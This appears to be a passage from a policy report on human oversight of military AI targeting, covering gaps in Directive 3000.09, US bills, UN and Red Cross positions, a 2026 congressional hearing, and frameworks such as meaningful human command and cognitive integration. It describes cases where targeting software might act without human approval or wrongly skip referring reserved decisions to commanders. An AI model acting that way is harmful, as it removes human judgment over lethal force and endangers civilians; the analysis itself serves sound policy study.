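A system that only recommends targets can fall outside the directive, because the directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". In the strike on the missile battery, the directive would cover the guided missiles but not Maven, if Maven found the trucks, ranked them and suggested the rocket unit. In the directive's terms, an operator who looked at the target for only a few seconds would still have selected it. The directive would not cover the cyberattack on the radar either, because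 it explicitly excludes cyberspace capabilities.

Maven is still subject to other rules, including the laws of war and the department's ethical principles for AI, but not to the senior review designed for autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software kill chain as a weapon system. That would put the programs that shape the decision under review, but reviewers would struggle to keep up. The department wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release, so reviewers who took two months would always be examining an old version.

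### A rewrite and several bills

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the policy every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but coverage of a congressional hearing two weeks later still cited the 2023 version. It is not publicly clear whether a revised version exists.

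In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what the department was doing to reduce the risks of such a fast rewrite. He argued that a friendly-fire incident or civilian deaths could lead a host country to withdraw basing or overflight rights, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing either. He was also concerned about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

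Members of Congress have proposed to put more of this into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, told the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. The proposals differ in how much they ask of the person who approves:

- The House committee's defence bill would tell the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.
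- The Senate committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The committee's framework would also require a way to stop a weapon and records of the data and logic behind each target.
- A separate bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports.

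The Senate bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* finds that the bill doesn't spell out what such judgment would look like. Writing the directive's phrase into law would make the requirement harder to repeal but no clearer.

The rule on non-AI sources would help the officer at the screen more, because it would restore the independent information that an approver tends to lose when a headquarters adopts a detector. A drone crew that looked at the coastal trucks would satisfy the rule, but a second detector would not, even if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether ordinary drone video counts when software chose where to point the camera.

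### The UN talks and the Red Cross

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so a single state can block the result. The talks had produced no binding treaty by 1 September 2026, when Bonnie Docherty addressed the group for Human Rights Watch (2026). The group's mandate required it to report to a conference of the convention's members later that year.

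Much of the argument is over what to call the human role. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Australia did not join them. Britain's military AI policy uses "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expert group has moved towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording is a compromise between supporters of "control" and governments that prefer the American term, "judgement", but it leaves open who decides what a context requires.

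The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons if people could intervene in time and if there were limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These rules could permit an automatic gun that defends a ship from missiles, but not a drone that searches a town for fighters.

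These demands concern weapons that attack by themselves, so this treaty would not cover Maven, much as Directive 3000.09 does not. The UN General Assembly opened a wider discussion of military AI in December 2024. In April 2025, the Red Cross told the secretary-general that decision-support software must help people make legal judgements instead of making the judgements for them.

### The September 2026 hearing

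On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that can't pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. Most of the rules don't cover systems that make recommendations, but the witnesses discussed them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their testimony.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Mysyshyn said that AI has cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that someone who supervises several systems at once can spot a wrong recommendation before it does harm.

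Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA was concerned that when software compresses the kill chain, investigators will struggle to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised real discernment before a strike. Even a record of how long an officer looked at each image couldn't prove that the officer was thinking about it.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a given environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Small changes in a statistical system's input can greatly change its output, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a complex one made a recommendation. By these criteria, Maven could need closer scrutiny than an old autonomous weapon that follows simple fixed rules.

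Auditing also has limits here. If a detector labels a fish lorry as a launcher, a good log would record the image, the score and the software version. Investigators still might not be able to explain the score, because a neural network calculates it using millions of numbers. They could, however, test the same version on similar images to learn how often it makes that mistake.

### Pfaff's three tests of fit

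Several writers have tried to describe what people should do if they can't check everything. Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, proposes judging people, software, data and procedures as a whole, by how well they fit the combat environment.

Pfaff starts from the difficulty of knowing when to trust a plan or an estimate of the enemy's intentions. If a detector labels an object as a tank, an analyst can check the image, so a record of past accuracy is a sensible reason to trust the detector. Plans and estimates of intentions can't be checked this way. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or work even though it rested on a coincidence in the data.

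He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a truck's type, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as why the truck is there, may remain unclear however much data the staff collects. Software is well suited to puzzles and can suggest explanations for mysteries, but the commander remains responsible for judging those explanations.

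Pfaff therefore proposes three tests. Representational fit is whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand. Inferential fit is whether it helps people form and test plausible explanations. Adaptive fit is whether feedback improves decisions over time.

For the missile battery, a display with good representational fit would show the village and the age of the image beside the launcher symbols. A display with good inferential fit would prompt the staff to consider whether the battery might be bait and suggest what evidence could help them find out. After the strike, a system with good adaptive fit would use images of the wreckage to correct its estimates, so that the same decoys would be less likely to fool it later.

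The tests' main weakness is that they depend on feedback. A headquarters may not learn for months whether it hit launchers or lorries, and the enemy can change its decoys in the meantime. The tests are also better suited to buying and improving a system than to using it, because their results don't show whether an officer with a four-minute launch window should trust a particular label.

### Meaningful human command

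Hepworth and colleagues, most of whom work at Australian universities, want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They define control as direct oversight of a system's actions, with enough awareness and time to intervene. In their view, requiring such oversight defeats the purpose of autonomy, since a force gains little from a machine that has to wait for a person. Such oversight can also fail in combat, because it needs a continuous link, which the enemy will try to jam.

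Under meaningful human command, a person sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. This follows the model of mission command, with software in place of a subordinate. The philosopher Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, in which commanders write instructions for foreseeable situations, much as patients write directives about their future medical care.

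A commander might order a group of armed drones to destroy any missile launcher inside a five-kilometre box on the coast between 9 p.m. and 2 a.m. The order could forbid attacks within 500 metres of a village and require the drones to return if their cameras failed. Jamming would not stop them, and the commander could attend to a convoy.

But the limits cover only what the commander foresaw. If villagers fled along the coast road and slept beside their lorries two kilometres away, the drones could mistake a lorry for a launcher without breaking any instruction. A human subordinate would probably see that the situation had changed and stop. Mission command relies on this ability. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, and that shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative carry over only in some contexts.

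They also argue that no gap in accountability arises, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. That chain includes people to hold responsible, but perhaps none of them knew about the lorry. The problem is also a current one. The hearing record in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* includes a New York Times article of August 2026 headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I.," although Hepworth and colleagues thought it would be difficult to name a fully autonomous weapon in successful use.

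### Cognitive integration

Another approach, cognitive integration, lets software run at its own speed but requires people to make, at a human pace, any decisions that commanders have named in advance. In a similar scheme from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, people approve decisions that could commit a country to a wider conflict. They supervise faster actions and can intervene, and they influence everything else by setting its purpose and thresholds.

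For the missile battery, the decisions reserved for humans might be whether to open fire, whether to accept harm in the village, and whether to attack a network that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. Software could track the trucks, time the jamming and update the aim without human approval. Some forms of deliberate delay would fit this approach. Wondrasek describes Eli Talbert's proposal to separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorises the attack, and to require a one-sentence reason for the choice.

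Of the three approaches, only this one guarantees a pause before particular decisions, but someone has to recognise those decisions when they arise. In the hypothetical crisis over the strait, the spiral began when software jammed a radar during a routine test, and few commanders would have reserved that decision. If software also identifies which decisions are reserved, it may classify the nuclear network as an ordinary one and not refer the decision to the commander. Even with a reserved decision, the commander may take an hour and still rely on a picture that software assembled in seconds.

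### Missile salvos and the case for less approval

The military argument against requiring human approval for every action is strongest for missile defence. Suppose ten anti-ship missiles come over the horizon together, 30 kilometres from a ship, at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, the officer will approve the last one just as that missile hits. Requiring each approval would get crew members killed and protect few civilians, because the targets are unmanned.

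Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting supervised systems from senior review when they defend a ship or base against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. An officer exercises judgement by deciding when, where and for how long to switch on the automatic mode. This arrangement is reasonable but risks hitting friendly aircraft, as happened in 2003 when Patriot missiles hit two. It works best where no airliners or friendly aircraft should be in the sky.

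The time-pressure argument is weaker for lists of land targets than for incoming missiles. The coastal battery will not hit the headquarters in 100 seconds, and if the convoy is hours away, the staff has time to send a drone. Some launchers leave too little time, such as those about to fire or those that move every 15 minutes, but a commander can identify these cases and treat them separately.

Supporters of automation also cite the volume of detections. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, which describes human cognition as the limiting factor. That is too many for one officer, but at five minutes each, the checks would take 1,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 25 people, and not every detection becomes a target. An army that can build the software can probably find 25 reviewers, but finding an independent source of information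 for each check is harder.

Human Rights Watch and other groups would go much further. In a joint statement in June 2026, they called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt rules, including a requirement that the speed and scale of operations stay within human cognitive capacity. Commanders will object that an enemy who ignores the moratorium gains an advantage. This is only partly convincing for attacks on land targets, because the attacker chooses how many targets to nominate and can slow down when the reviewers fall behind.

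Jamming is a harder problem because a drone that has lost its link can't receive approval to attack. A commander could allow it to finish an attack on a truck its pilot had already chosen, but not to search for another target. With this restriction, the drone would sometimes return without firing, and in some cases a launcher it failed to attack would sink a ship.
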